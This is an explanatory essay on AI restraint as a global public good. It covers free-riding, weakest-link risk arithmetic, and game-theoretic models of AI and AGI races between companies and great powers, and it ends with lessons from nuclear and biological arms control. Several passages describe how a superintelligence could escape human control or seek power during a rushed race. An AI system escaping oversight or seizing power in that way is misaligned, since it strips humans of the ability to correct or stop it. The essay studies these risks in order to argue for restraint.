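# Mutual restraint in AI as a global public good: companies, great powers, the arms race and superintelligence

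## Restraint as a global public good

Mutual restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) means that every party able to take a dangerous step with AI holds back on the understanding that the others will too. The parties are mainly the frontier AI companies, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and the governments of the United States and China. The three steps that matter most are racing to build the most powerful AI, handing nuclear and other major military decisions to AI, and releasing a superintelligence (an AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) that nobody can control. If every party able to take these steps holds back, everyone in the world is safer, including people who had no part in the arrangement. Economists call a benefit that reaches everyone in this way a global public good, and they have a theory of why the world so often fails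 to produce such goods even when everybody wants them.

### Public goods and free riders

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for everybody else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from enjoying it once it exists. The classic example, which Whiteside (2009) uses in a book review, is the lighthouse. Its beam serves a hundred ships as well as one, and the keeper cannot hide it from a captain who paid nothing.

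Most goods are rival, excludable or both. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025) sorts goods into the usual four types, with international examples. A cross-border oil reserve is both rival and excludable, which makes it a private good. A satellite network is non-rival, but its owner can exclude people, so it is a club good. Anyone can catch ocean fish, but each fish caught leaves one fewer for others. Disease eradication is non-rival and non-excludable everywhere in the world, which makes it a global public good.

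Goods that pass both tests are hard to provide because anyone who will benefit regardless has a reason to let others pay, which economists call free-riding. Smallpox shows how strong this incentive can be. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett put the extra cost of eradicating the disease at about $100 million, spread over roughly ten years, and the saving at about $1.35 billion every year afterwards, a return of some 459 to 1. Even so, countries gave little beyond what the World Health Assembly had obliged them to give, and the programme nearly failed.

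Within a country, the state deals with free riders by force, through taxes, conscription and fines. There is no world government to do the same to states, so any arrangement between them has to give each member its own reasons to stay in.

### Barrett's five types

The reasons differ from good to good. Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) is organized around five types of global public good, which differ in what their supply depends on. The table below follows Barrett's summary, as reproduced in an essay on superintelligence by AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI.

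| Type | Supply depends on | Example | Money needed? | Enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The one best effort, by a country or a coalition | Asteroid defence | Yes, if countries provide it together | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Disease eradication | In some cases | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Climate change mitigation | Yes, with rich countries helping poor ones | Yes |
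| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons | No | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | No | No, once enough countries take part |

Mutual restraint is a hard global public good to provide, even though it costs nothing to build. Asteroid defence can be provided by a single country. If that country stands to lose more from an impact than the defence would cost, it has reason to pay for the whole thing, and the defence still works if other countries contribute nothing. Restraint is different because no country can abstain on another's behalf, and one country's wealth and goodwill cannot make up for another's decision to go ahead.

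Enforcement then depends on punishment, which is harder to threaten credibly when there are many parties. In a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett argues that a threat deters only if it is severe, so that the cheat ends up worse off than if it had cooperated, and credible, so that the parties who must carry it out are better off doing so than letting the matter drop. The usual punishment for breaking an agreement is to stop cooperating in return. This works between two countries. If Canada resumed polluting the Great Lakes, the United States would have every reason to resume too, and both know it. Among many countries, those that retaliate also lose the benefits they were getting from one another, and the more of them there are, the more they lose. So they tend to carry on without the defector, as other countries did with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse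 gases after the United States declined to ratify it. By this reasoning, a restraint that binds two great powers is easier to enforce than one that binds every capable developer in the world.

The five types can overlap. In the 2006 chapter, Barrett sorted goods by how contributions add up (best shot, weakest link, sum of all) and treated mutual restraint separately, as a pattern of incentives. His example of mutual restraint was the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which also depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. A good could also be both mutual restraint and weakest link, since the first term describes what the parties must do and the second describes how their conduct combines.

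### The three abstentions

The duty not to race falls on two sets of rivals. Ferguson (2026) distinguishes a race among a handful of companies from a race between two superpowers, and finds that only money and physical limits restrain either. An opinion article, The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), puts roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States, 15 percent in China and about 5 percent in the European Union. If those figures are even roughly right, a slowdown in two countries would cover most of that capacity. It would give developers time to make each generation of systems safe before building the next, and lower the chance that somebody in a hurry loses control. A farmer in Kenya would benefit from that lower risk without reducing anyone else's benefit. So would a company that ignored the slowdown and kept going, which is the free-rider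 problem.

Every nuclear-armed state has to take part in keeping humans in charge of nuclear decisions. Keeping them in charge of other major military decisions also involves any state whose forces could start a large war, and the companies that supply armed forces with models, since a supplier can refuse certain uses. This restraint lowers the chance that a machine's error starts a war. Blomquist and colleagues give a low risk of world-scale war as a clear example of a global public good. A neutral country benefits from it as much as a nuclear power does. The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, have at least accepted the nuclear part of this restraint on paper, stating in November 2024 that decisions about nuclear weapons should not pass to AI.

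Humanity's continued control of its future clearly meets both tests of a public good: no one can be excluded from it, and one person's benefit does not reduce another's. Anyone able to build an uncontrollable superintelligence has a duty not to release it. That group is probably small at first, but it could grow. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that limits on research into better algorithms are much harder to monitor than limits on access to compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on). As algorithms improve, any compute not covered by an agreement can produce more capable AI.

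It is easy to call anything one favours a public good. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book, accused him of doing this with human rights and with bans on therapeutic cloning. He argued that the concept appeals because everyone can recognise the outcome as a benefit, whatever their moral commitments. An outcome that people collectively desire is different from one that is desirable according to some moral theory.

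The three abstentions do not meet that standard equally well. Hardly anyone wants an uncontrolled superintelligence, and few would argue publicly for letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. Not racing is more contested. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports restraint but still considers delaying the benefits of safe superintelligence a real drawback. In a primer summarised in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville and Baum (2021) note that AI races are not necessarily dangerous and might even bring socially beneficial AI sooner. A race becomes a public bad when the interest in speed conflicts with the interest in safety. Anyone who claims that a slowdown is a global public good therefore needs to argue that this is happening.

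### One release is enough

The third abstention is also a weakest-link good. Barrett's 2006 chapter describes a close parallel in defence against a bioterrorist attack, where a pathogen that gets out in any one country exposes all the others. He expected governments to spend too little on prevention, since most of the benefit goes to foreigners, and more on limiting the damage at home, for instance by stockpiling vaccine. There is no obvious counterpart to the stockpile for an AI that people can no longer correct or stop, so governments would have to rely almost entirely on prevention.

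A little arithmetic shows what this does to the odds. Suppose ten developers work independently, and each has a 2 percent chance in any year of a bad release, meaning the release of a powerful system that it wrongly believes it can control. The figures are only an illustration. The chance that one developer gets through the year safely is 0.98. The chance that all ten do is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.817. The chance of at least one bad release is therefore

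1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18,

about 18 percent, nine times what any single developer would report as its own risk. Over ten such years the figure climbs to about 87 percent.

Now let one developer halve its own risk, at some expense, from 2 percent to 1. The yearly total falls from 18.3 to 17.5 percent. From inside that company the effort looks almost pointless, and its competitors get the same improvement free. Let one careless developer run a 20 percent risk instead, and the total rises to 33 percent. In that case the nine others could make themselves perfectly safe and the world would still face 20 percent. (In Barrett's pure weakest-link case only the worst performer counts. Here everyone's care counts for something, but one bad performer can swamp the rest.)

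This calculation assumes that the ten firms fail independently. If all ten relied on the same flawed safety test, they would tend to fail together, and the chance of at least one failure would drop towards the 2 percent of a single firm. But competition raises the 2 percent itself, because a developer that fears being overtaken has a reason to test less.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, applies the unilateralist's curse, which holds that when well-meaning actors with imperfect knowledge decide separately, adding more of them raises the odds that someone takes a harmful step by mistake. If ten honest teams each estimate how controllable a system is, their estimates will scatter around the truth, and the team that most overestimates its controllability is the one that releases it. A rule that no one releases a system until others have checked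 the estimate would partly address this problem.

### Two dilemmas

Why would parties that all prefer restraint fail to restrain themselves? Game theory has two standard answers, and they call for different remedies.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. Barrett's ozone case has this structure. A complete ban on the harmful chemicals may leave every country better off, but each country would most like the others to ban them while it does not. Better information doesn't solve the problem, because a party that knows its rival has stopped can still gain by defecting. Only a penalty for defecting or a reward for restraint changes the incentives.

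In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself, and defects only for fear that the other will. The textbook example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can bring down a stag if both hold their positions, but either can catch a hare alone, and a hunter who doubts his partner goes for the hare. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, describes the two powers in these terms, saying restraint is rational for each only if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained. The remedy is verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement.

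A coordination problem and a prisoner's dilemma are hard to tell apart from the outside. Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* describes the companies' predicament in a way many people in the industry would accept, saying that each may prefer a more cautious industry but none wants to be the only cautious firm. That is true in both cases. They differ in what a company would do if it were certain that all the others had stopped. Barrett drew the same distinction for smallpox. If the last country with the disease gains by eliminating it once every other country has done so, the world needs only coordination. If that country would still rather not eliminate it, the world faces a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett concluded that the last country did gain.

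For AI, the answer depends on what each party expects to get if it builds superintelligence first. A party that expects a system that obeys its owner will be tempted to keep racing even if the others stop, so it faces a prisoner's dilemma. A party that expects a system that obeys nobody has no reason to race except fear of the others. Which game the parties are in therefore depends on whether they think superintelligence can be controlled, a technical question on which they may disagree. Two governments can face the same facts and still be in different games because one has more confidence in its engineers.

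Knowingly releasing an uncontrollable system fits neither dilemma well, since the releaser loses along with everyone else. A developer is more likely to release one by mistake, and the race makes that mistake likely. Barrett (1999) observed that when a prisoner's dilemma is played only once, with no authority above the players, the collective good is lost. When play repeats, each side can retaliate in the next round, and that prospect deters both from betrayal. Restraint over uncontrollable systems lacks this deterrent, because a release that nobody can reverse may leave no next round.

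### How the frame came to AI

The 2016 essay by AI Impacts was an early attempt to sort the problems of superintelligence into Barrett's categories. It deals with a world in which governments lead development, and the danger it puts first is capture, in which leaders who control a superintelligence might keep its benefits for their own country, or for their allies within it. Preventing capture is a mutual-restraint good because it depends on countries refraining from it. The essay classes the technical problem of keeping the system under control, taken by itself, as a single-best-effort good like asteroid defence, on the reasoning that some country would find it worth solving alone.

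The essay argues that if countries expect the winner to take everything, they will see any other country close to superintelligence as a threat. They will then race to catch up and put speed ahead of safety. This failure of restraint leaves the control problem unsolved, when one careful country might otherwise have solved it. As remedies, the essay proposes treaties, norms and customary law, modelled on the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

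That scheme needs updating in two ways. Companies now lead development, so restraint has to bind firms as well as states. And "single best effort" describes discovering a control method better than using it. One laboratory could find the method and publish it, as one country's researchers developed polio vaccine for the world, but every developer would then have to apply it, even though doing so would slow its work somewhat. The good would therefore depend on whichever developer made the least effort.

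Later writers mostly applied the idea to things to supply rather than things to refrain from. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argued that AI safety may be underfunded by default because it is a public good, and proposed an international Safety Project to which governments and companies would contribute researchers, compute and access to models. Blomquist and her fifteen co-authors, from institutions including Oxford, Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Carnegie Endowment, gave the fullest treatment in 2025. They compare several candidates for the public good, including safe systems, shared scientific knowledge, the capacity to govern AI and human agency. They attribute the market failure to the fact that a company pays the whole cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit.

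Their paper also matches parts of AI safety to types of supply. Common standards for safety assessment need everyone's combined effort, basic monitoring has to reach the weakest jurisdiction, and a breakthrough in verification methods needs only one success. The list leaves out mutual restraint, which tilts the discussion towards research budgets and shared tools, where the obstacle is money. The obstacle to the three abstentions is that temptation or fear makes a party go ahead.

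### Objections

Blomquist and colleagues themselves raise most of the difficulties with calling safety a global public good. Their first worry is that the label could weaken responsibility. At present people can point to a few leading companies and states and say that safety is their job, but if it becomes everybody's job, in practice nobody may do it. They propose fitting the remedy to the problem, by using national rules first where those suffice and not negotiating internationally over things a single firm could do. Restraint has a further defence against this worry, because everyone benefits from it but only those able to build or deploy the dangerous system have anything to abstain from.

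A company can use the collective action problem as an excuse to carry on, by saying it would gladly stop if the others did. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made roughly this point when the heads of several American laboratories called for a slowdown in September 2026. The Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports him saying that laboratories wanting to slow down need nobody's permission, and that their appeals to government were requests for protection from competition. The companies can partly answer this criticism with the weakest-link calculation, in which one firm's pause changes the total risk very little. But a pause does change that firm's own contribution to the risk, so a firm that could test more carefully without giving up much cannot use the calculation as an excuse.

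The harder objection is that stopping the race would preserve existing inequality, which would benefit the current leaders most. Aidan Gomez, who founded the smaller laboratory Cohere, asked in the same article whether a handful of dominant Silicon Valley companies should set safety standards for the whole world. Blomquist and colleagues link this concern to poorer countries' earlier fear that limits on emissions would hold back their industries. They doubt that a promise of future abundance from AI will satisfy governments that have no say now. Carlsmith's main worry about international restraint is similarly that many versions of it concentrate power and centralise AI development.

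The ozone agreement offers a partial answer to this objection. From 1990 it paid developing countries the extra cost of complying and restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so that joining left poorer members no worse off. An AI agreement could likewise compensate countries for restraint with access to safe systems or a role in making the rules. The objection also applies more to some of the three abstentions than to others. A country without nuclear weapons gives up nothing when nuclear powers keep humans in command of theirs, and no country is worse off if nobody builds a machine that nobody controls. A general slowdown, however, would freeze the ranking of countries, so those behind would need real compensation.

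The last difficulty is that safety work is hard to separate from capability work. A better method for seeing what goes on inside a model may help people oversee it, but may also help engineers build a stronger one. Sharing safety research can therefore strengthen a rival, and a company can pass off an advance in capability as an advance in safety. Blomquist and colleagues reply that some safety work, such as testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms, can be cleanly separated, and that trusted intermediaries could handle part of the rest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly looks for "areas of mutual interest" in which developers risk little by working together.

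Restraint seems to avoid this objection, but only while the halt is total, because a party that merely stops has nothing to share. Carlsmith calls a plain halt "red-lighting" and thinks it is the simplest regime to design. If the parties want safety research to continue during the halt, or want a procedure for approving the next step, someone has to decide which experiments count as safety research, and joint evaluators may need to see algorithms that each side would prefer to keep secret.

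## Why a race to superintelligence can defeat every racer

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would bring "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and wanted the United States to build it first. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the beliefs that make a race look necessary, and argue that anyone who holds those beliefs should want to avoid the race.

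### What a racer has to believe

The main belief behind the race is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage over every other state. For that to happen, the leap in capability has to be very fast, because otherwise rivals would build their own systems and keep pace. The system also has to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a state that can still destroy a few of its enemy's cities isn't at that enemy's mercy.

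The racer must also believe that states put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean. A government that had never thought about it would have no reason to hurry.

Katzke and Futerman assume all this without arguing for it. Someone who rejects the assumptions can also reject their conclusion, but must then give up the strongest reason to race.

### Three dangers

If a nuclear power learned that a rival would soon be able to disarm it, it would have to act before the rival gained that ability, because resistance afterwards would be useless. Bombing data centres and chip factories might bring nuclear retaliation. But a government could convince itself that a cyberattack or a conventional strike would stay limited, and choose that risk over certain subjection. (Some strategists want to use this fear as a deterrent, by threatening to sabotage any project that gets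 too far ahead.) In a 2024 war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rivals might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then they aren't racing. The leader might keep its project secret, but enormous data centres and their power supply are hard to hide. Or the rivals might think they can win and so keep racing rather than attack, but that requires a race so close that it leaves no time for safety. Spying makes things worse, because rivals who can steal the research keep up and those who can't have more reason to attack.

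A government might race because its rival has not started, hoping to finish before it does. But *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race as well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) judges that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American attempt to get there first could prompt China to start racing.

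Rendall and colleagues are less sure about war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over activity that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the United States and China could already end up fighting. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If Fearon is right, states have less reason to start a preventive war, but winning the race would not give them a decisive advantage either.

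The next danger is loss of control, which is both more serious and more likely if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, as the racers assume. A machine able to defeat every army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. And one state's system can overpower all others only if it pulls ahead of them very quickly, perhaps because AI has begun to improve itself. Methods that controlled a weaker system may then fail on a much stronger one, with hardly any time to invent new ones. Meanwhile, the race draws researchers away from safety. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely in the world the racers describe than in a slower one, though they don't estimate how likely it is.

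The remaining danger is that even an obedient system would give its commander the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, whether that commander was a company, a project leader or part of the security services. A coup would become far easier, and democracy would depend on the goodwill of a few people. An AI that refused unlawful orders, as soldiers should, might help. But the public would need to debate which orders it should refuse, and they can't do that if the programme is secret and rushed.

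### How much trust restraint needs

States have a reason to race despite this danger, because a state that holds back alone may end up at another's mercy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

An example shows how much trust that takes. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the state making the choice.

| | The other restrains itself | The other races |
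|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 2 |

A state does better by racing if its rival races (2 against 0) and by holding back if its rival holds back (10 against 8). Joint restraint and a joint race are therefore both stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, because neither state gains by changing course alone.

Now let *p* be the probability that the other side restrains itself. On average restraint is worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 6*p* + 2. Restraint is better when

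10*p* > 6*p* + 2, that is, when *p* > 0.5.

So a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman use different numbers: 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone. (This reads their table with the column player's payoff first, the only order that makes sense.) With those numbers, a chance of about 11 percent that the other state will hold back is enough. They infer that the worse a joint race looks compared with joint restraint, the less trust a state needs, so verification can be far from perfect.

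The 8 in the table conceals a judgement about risk. Suppose that racing alone is worth 12 if the winner keeps control of its system and −28 if it loses control, which happens with probability *q*. The average is then

12(1 − *q*) − 28*q* = 12 − 40*q*.

At a 10 percent risk, racing while the rival has stopped has the original payoff of 8. At 5 percent, the payoff is 10, the same as for joint restraint. Below 5 percent, with the other payoffs held fixed, a state does better to race even when its rival has stopped, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma, which inspection alone can't solve. Above 5 percent, the confidence a state needs that its rival will stop is 0.05/*q*, where *q* is the risk, so raising the risk from 10 to 20 percent lowers the required confidence from 50 to 25 percent.

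Two officials who disagree about whether the risk is 3 percent or 15 therefore disagree about which game their country is playing. The size of the prize matters too. If a controlled win were worth 20 instead of 12, racing alone would beat joint restraint up to a risk of about 21 percent. Few people would call a 3 percent chance of losing control negligible, yet in this example the state still races at that risk. Katzke and Futerman therefore go too far when they write as though any non-negligible chance of disaster were enough to make states prefer restraint.

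A higher risk should also make the joint race worse, and if the value of that race fell below 0, a state would do better to stay out even if its rival raced. Katzke and Futerman avoid this result by assuming that states regard complete subjection as no better than extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton, by contrast, thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the first atomic test burning up the atmosphere.

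### Trading safety for speed

Real developers choose how careful to be as well as whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That team's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

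A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that trims its precautions slightly becomes a little more likely to win and a little more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the two effects balance at

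*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower it. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2, so that the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

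| Chance of disaster | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it knows it is weak. Surprisingly, when all capabilities are public, even the leader takes risks if its lead is narrow, because it sets its level of safety equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between the teams.

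The pattern has exceptions. Extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters a great deal (a high μ) and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from about 2 percent with two teams to about 0.5 percent with five. This is because only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team rarely beats four others. When enmity and μ are both low, full information can be safer than private information.

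People in one laboratory game behaved somewhat as the theory predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to their opponents' earlier choices, and that those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Their general appetite for risk did not fully explain this. A game played by volunteers is weak evidence about governments, but the result suggests that a slowdown has to give whoever is behind some reason to stay careful.

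### When luck matters

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a lead affects who wins. At *m* = 0, the result is a coin toss. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 62 percent of the time at *m* = 5 and over 99 percent at *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

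More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because racers are tempted to cut corners on safety only if a small lead is likely to determine who wins. Decisiveness also changes how information about rivals affects safety. If rivals learn that they are far apart, they compete less, but if they learn that they are close, both cut corners. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public information makes the race safer when decisiveness, *m*, is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher.

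The race to build the atomic bomb arguably became more decisive over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a weapon. It then spent heavily on the project and relatively less on safety. If AI follows the same course, developers will be most tempted to cut corners on safety near the end of the race.

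The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the harm that secrecy can do. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had built 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible disclosure of the Soviet numbers might have prevented the American buildup. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the facts were public and the gap was small. The launch set off a sprint, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. These examples show governments hurrying, but not how much safety anyone gave up, so they illustrate the model without testing it.

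Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster too. Each side then benefits less from its own precautions, because the other's carelessness may undo them, so both have more reason to free-ride. When neither side knows its own or the other's capabilities and enmity is 0.9, giving winner and loser an equal effect on safety cuts each side's precautions by 45 percent.

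Rivals who want to stop may still benefit from sharing information. The parties in these models can't make agreements, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information may do more good when they can, because each side can then make its restraint depend on the other's. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high, but a slower pace is harder to sustain when they can't see each other's capabilities.

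### RAND's model of the choice to accelerate

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when two countries would choose to speed up in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They assume that one of the two will develop AGI. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first country to develop AGI receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is below a half. If either accelerates, both suffer harm *c*, which covers everything from new weapons to loss of control.

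Suppose the other country keeps to the baseline. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but it costs *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a coordination game, in which joint caution is stable, if *c* is larger. Say that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and *x* is 0.3. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If the shared cost is 10, both countries accelerate. If it is 25, they can both hold back, provided each expects the other to.

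Joint acceleration is stable however large the loss *c* is, because a country whose rival has already accelerated will suffer *c* either way. It is also pointless, because each country has the same even chance of coming first as it would if neither accelerated, and both suffer *c*.

This result assumes that a second accelerating country adds no danger of its own, an assumption Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. Two careless developers are more likely than one to cause a disaster. If the second added more than 16 to the expected cost in this example, a country would do better to stay cautious even while its rival sped up.

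Another version has the countries keep to one pace until AGI arrives, collecting returns from ordinary AI in each round. Joint caution is then stable if

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*,

where *p* is now the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, *C* is the return from joint caution and *F* the return from accelerating alone. Take the case where the cost is 10, so that accelerating has a net gain of 6. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each round, caution holds as long as it earns about 0.3 more per round than accelerating alone would. At a 50 percent chance, it has to earn 6 more. When racing is tempting, then, restraint becomes harder to keep up as AGI comes to seem close. Models of a pause over time take this problem further.

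Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks and know that they do. If each government privately puts the shared cost at 25 but believes the other puts it at 10, each will expect the other to accelerate and will do so itself, though both would have preferred caution. The danger therefore has to be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows of it, knows that the other knows, and so on. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will keep favouring speed until the countries have ways to coordinate based on this knowledge and to verify each other's commitments.

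The blog post *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* observes that what one party considers reasonable hedging looks like aggression to another, and that even within one government, soldiers, intelligence analysts, scientists and politicians often disagree about the uncertainties.

### The case for winning

Powerful people still want to race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump, who insisted in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who said in August that it was important to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

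Someone who thinks that engineers will very probably keep a superintelligence under control has a good reason to favor racing. With the payoffs above, a state does better to race if it is right to put the risk of losing control below 5 percent. The model of Armstrong and colleagues also offers some support for getting well ahead, because when information is public, the leader takes more care as its lead grows.

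But the leader has to get that far ahead without provoking an attack or having its research stolen. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite a model by Stafford and co-authors in which a wider gap makes the race more dangerous between bitter rivals, though safer between rivals with little enmity. A 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found that 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Power-seeking AI isn't the same as AI that escapes control, so the survey doesn't give a value for *q*, but it does make it hard to be confident that the risk of losing control is under 5 percent.

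Others want to race because they think a democratic lead is safer than an authoritarian one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be preferable to Chinese or Russian dominance as long as the United States stayed a liberal democracy, but they doubt that it would, for the reasons given above about concentrated power. This is a sound reason to prefer joint restraint to a race. It carries less weight if restraint isn't available, because the danger to American democracy doesn't make a Chinese victory any better.

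The race may also reduce the caution that makes a democratic lead appealing. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding disasters, but find that a democracy is still less careful when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

The strongest argument for racing is that no treaty could be trusted. In the first example above, a state that sees only a 30 percent chance of its rival holding back should race, because racing is then worth 3.8 and restraint 3. Katzke and Futerman describe a similar predicament, in which the United States sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of its own system and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. On those figures, a treaty would change its decision only by reducing the chance of China building one to below 10 percent.

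Katzke and Futerman think a treaty could do this, because a project to build superintelligence would need data centres too big to hide. They draw on Coe and Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing other military secrets. This balance is easiest to strike when a technology's military use looks different from its civilian use and the technology is not yet woven into the economy. They expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions.

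The first condition is doubtful. Companies also train commercial models in very large data centres, so the size of a data centre doesn't show what its owner is working towards. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less computing power. They also suggest that the prospect of war might be enough to enforce an agreement, since rational states in a trust dilemma have no motive to cheat. But a government that puts the risk of losing control at 2 percent does have a motive, even if its rival puts it at 20 percent. An agreement with that government would need inspections that catch cheating early and a response severe enough to deter it.

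## Nuclear and biological weapons: restraint that held and restraint that failed

Since 1945 governments have tried to limit nuclear and biological weapons in four main ways. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since the bombing of Nagasaki. Most states have promised never to acquire one, and nine countries have them instead of the dozens that observers once predicted. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, capped their nuclear arsenals, but the last cap expired in February 2026. Most of the world has also renounced biological weapons, though the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban almost from the day it took effect.

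### The nuclear taboo

The nuclear powers have no treaty among themselves against using nuclear weapons. They also have no inspectors to check that nobody uses them, and don't need any, because nobody could hide a nuclear attack.

Fear of retaliation explains much of the nuclear powers' restraint, but they have also spared countries that could not hit back. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, when it had far more of them than the Soviet Union, or in Vietnam, which it left in defeat. The Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan, where it also lost. Political scientists attribute this to a nuclear taboo, a shared sense that using these weapons is out of the question even where it might work. It is hard to tell how much of the restraint the taboo explains, because North Korea and North Vietnam had powerful allies that might have retaliated for them, and leaders may have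 doubted that the bomb would win such wars.

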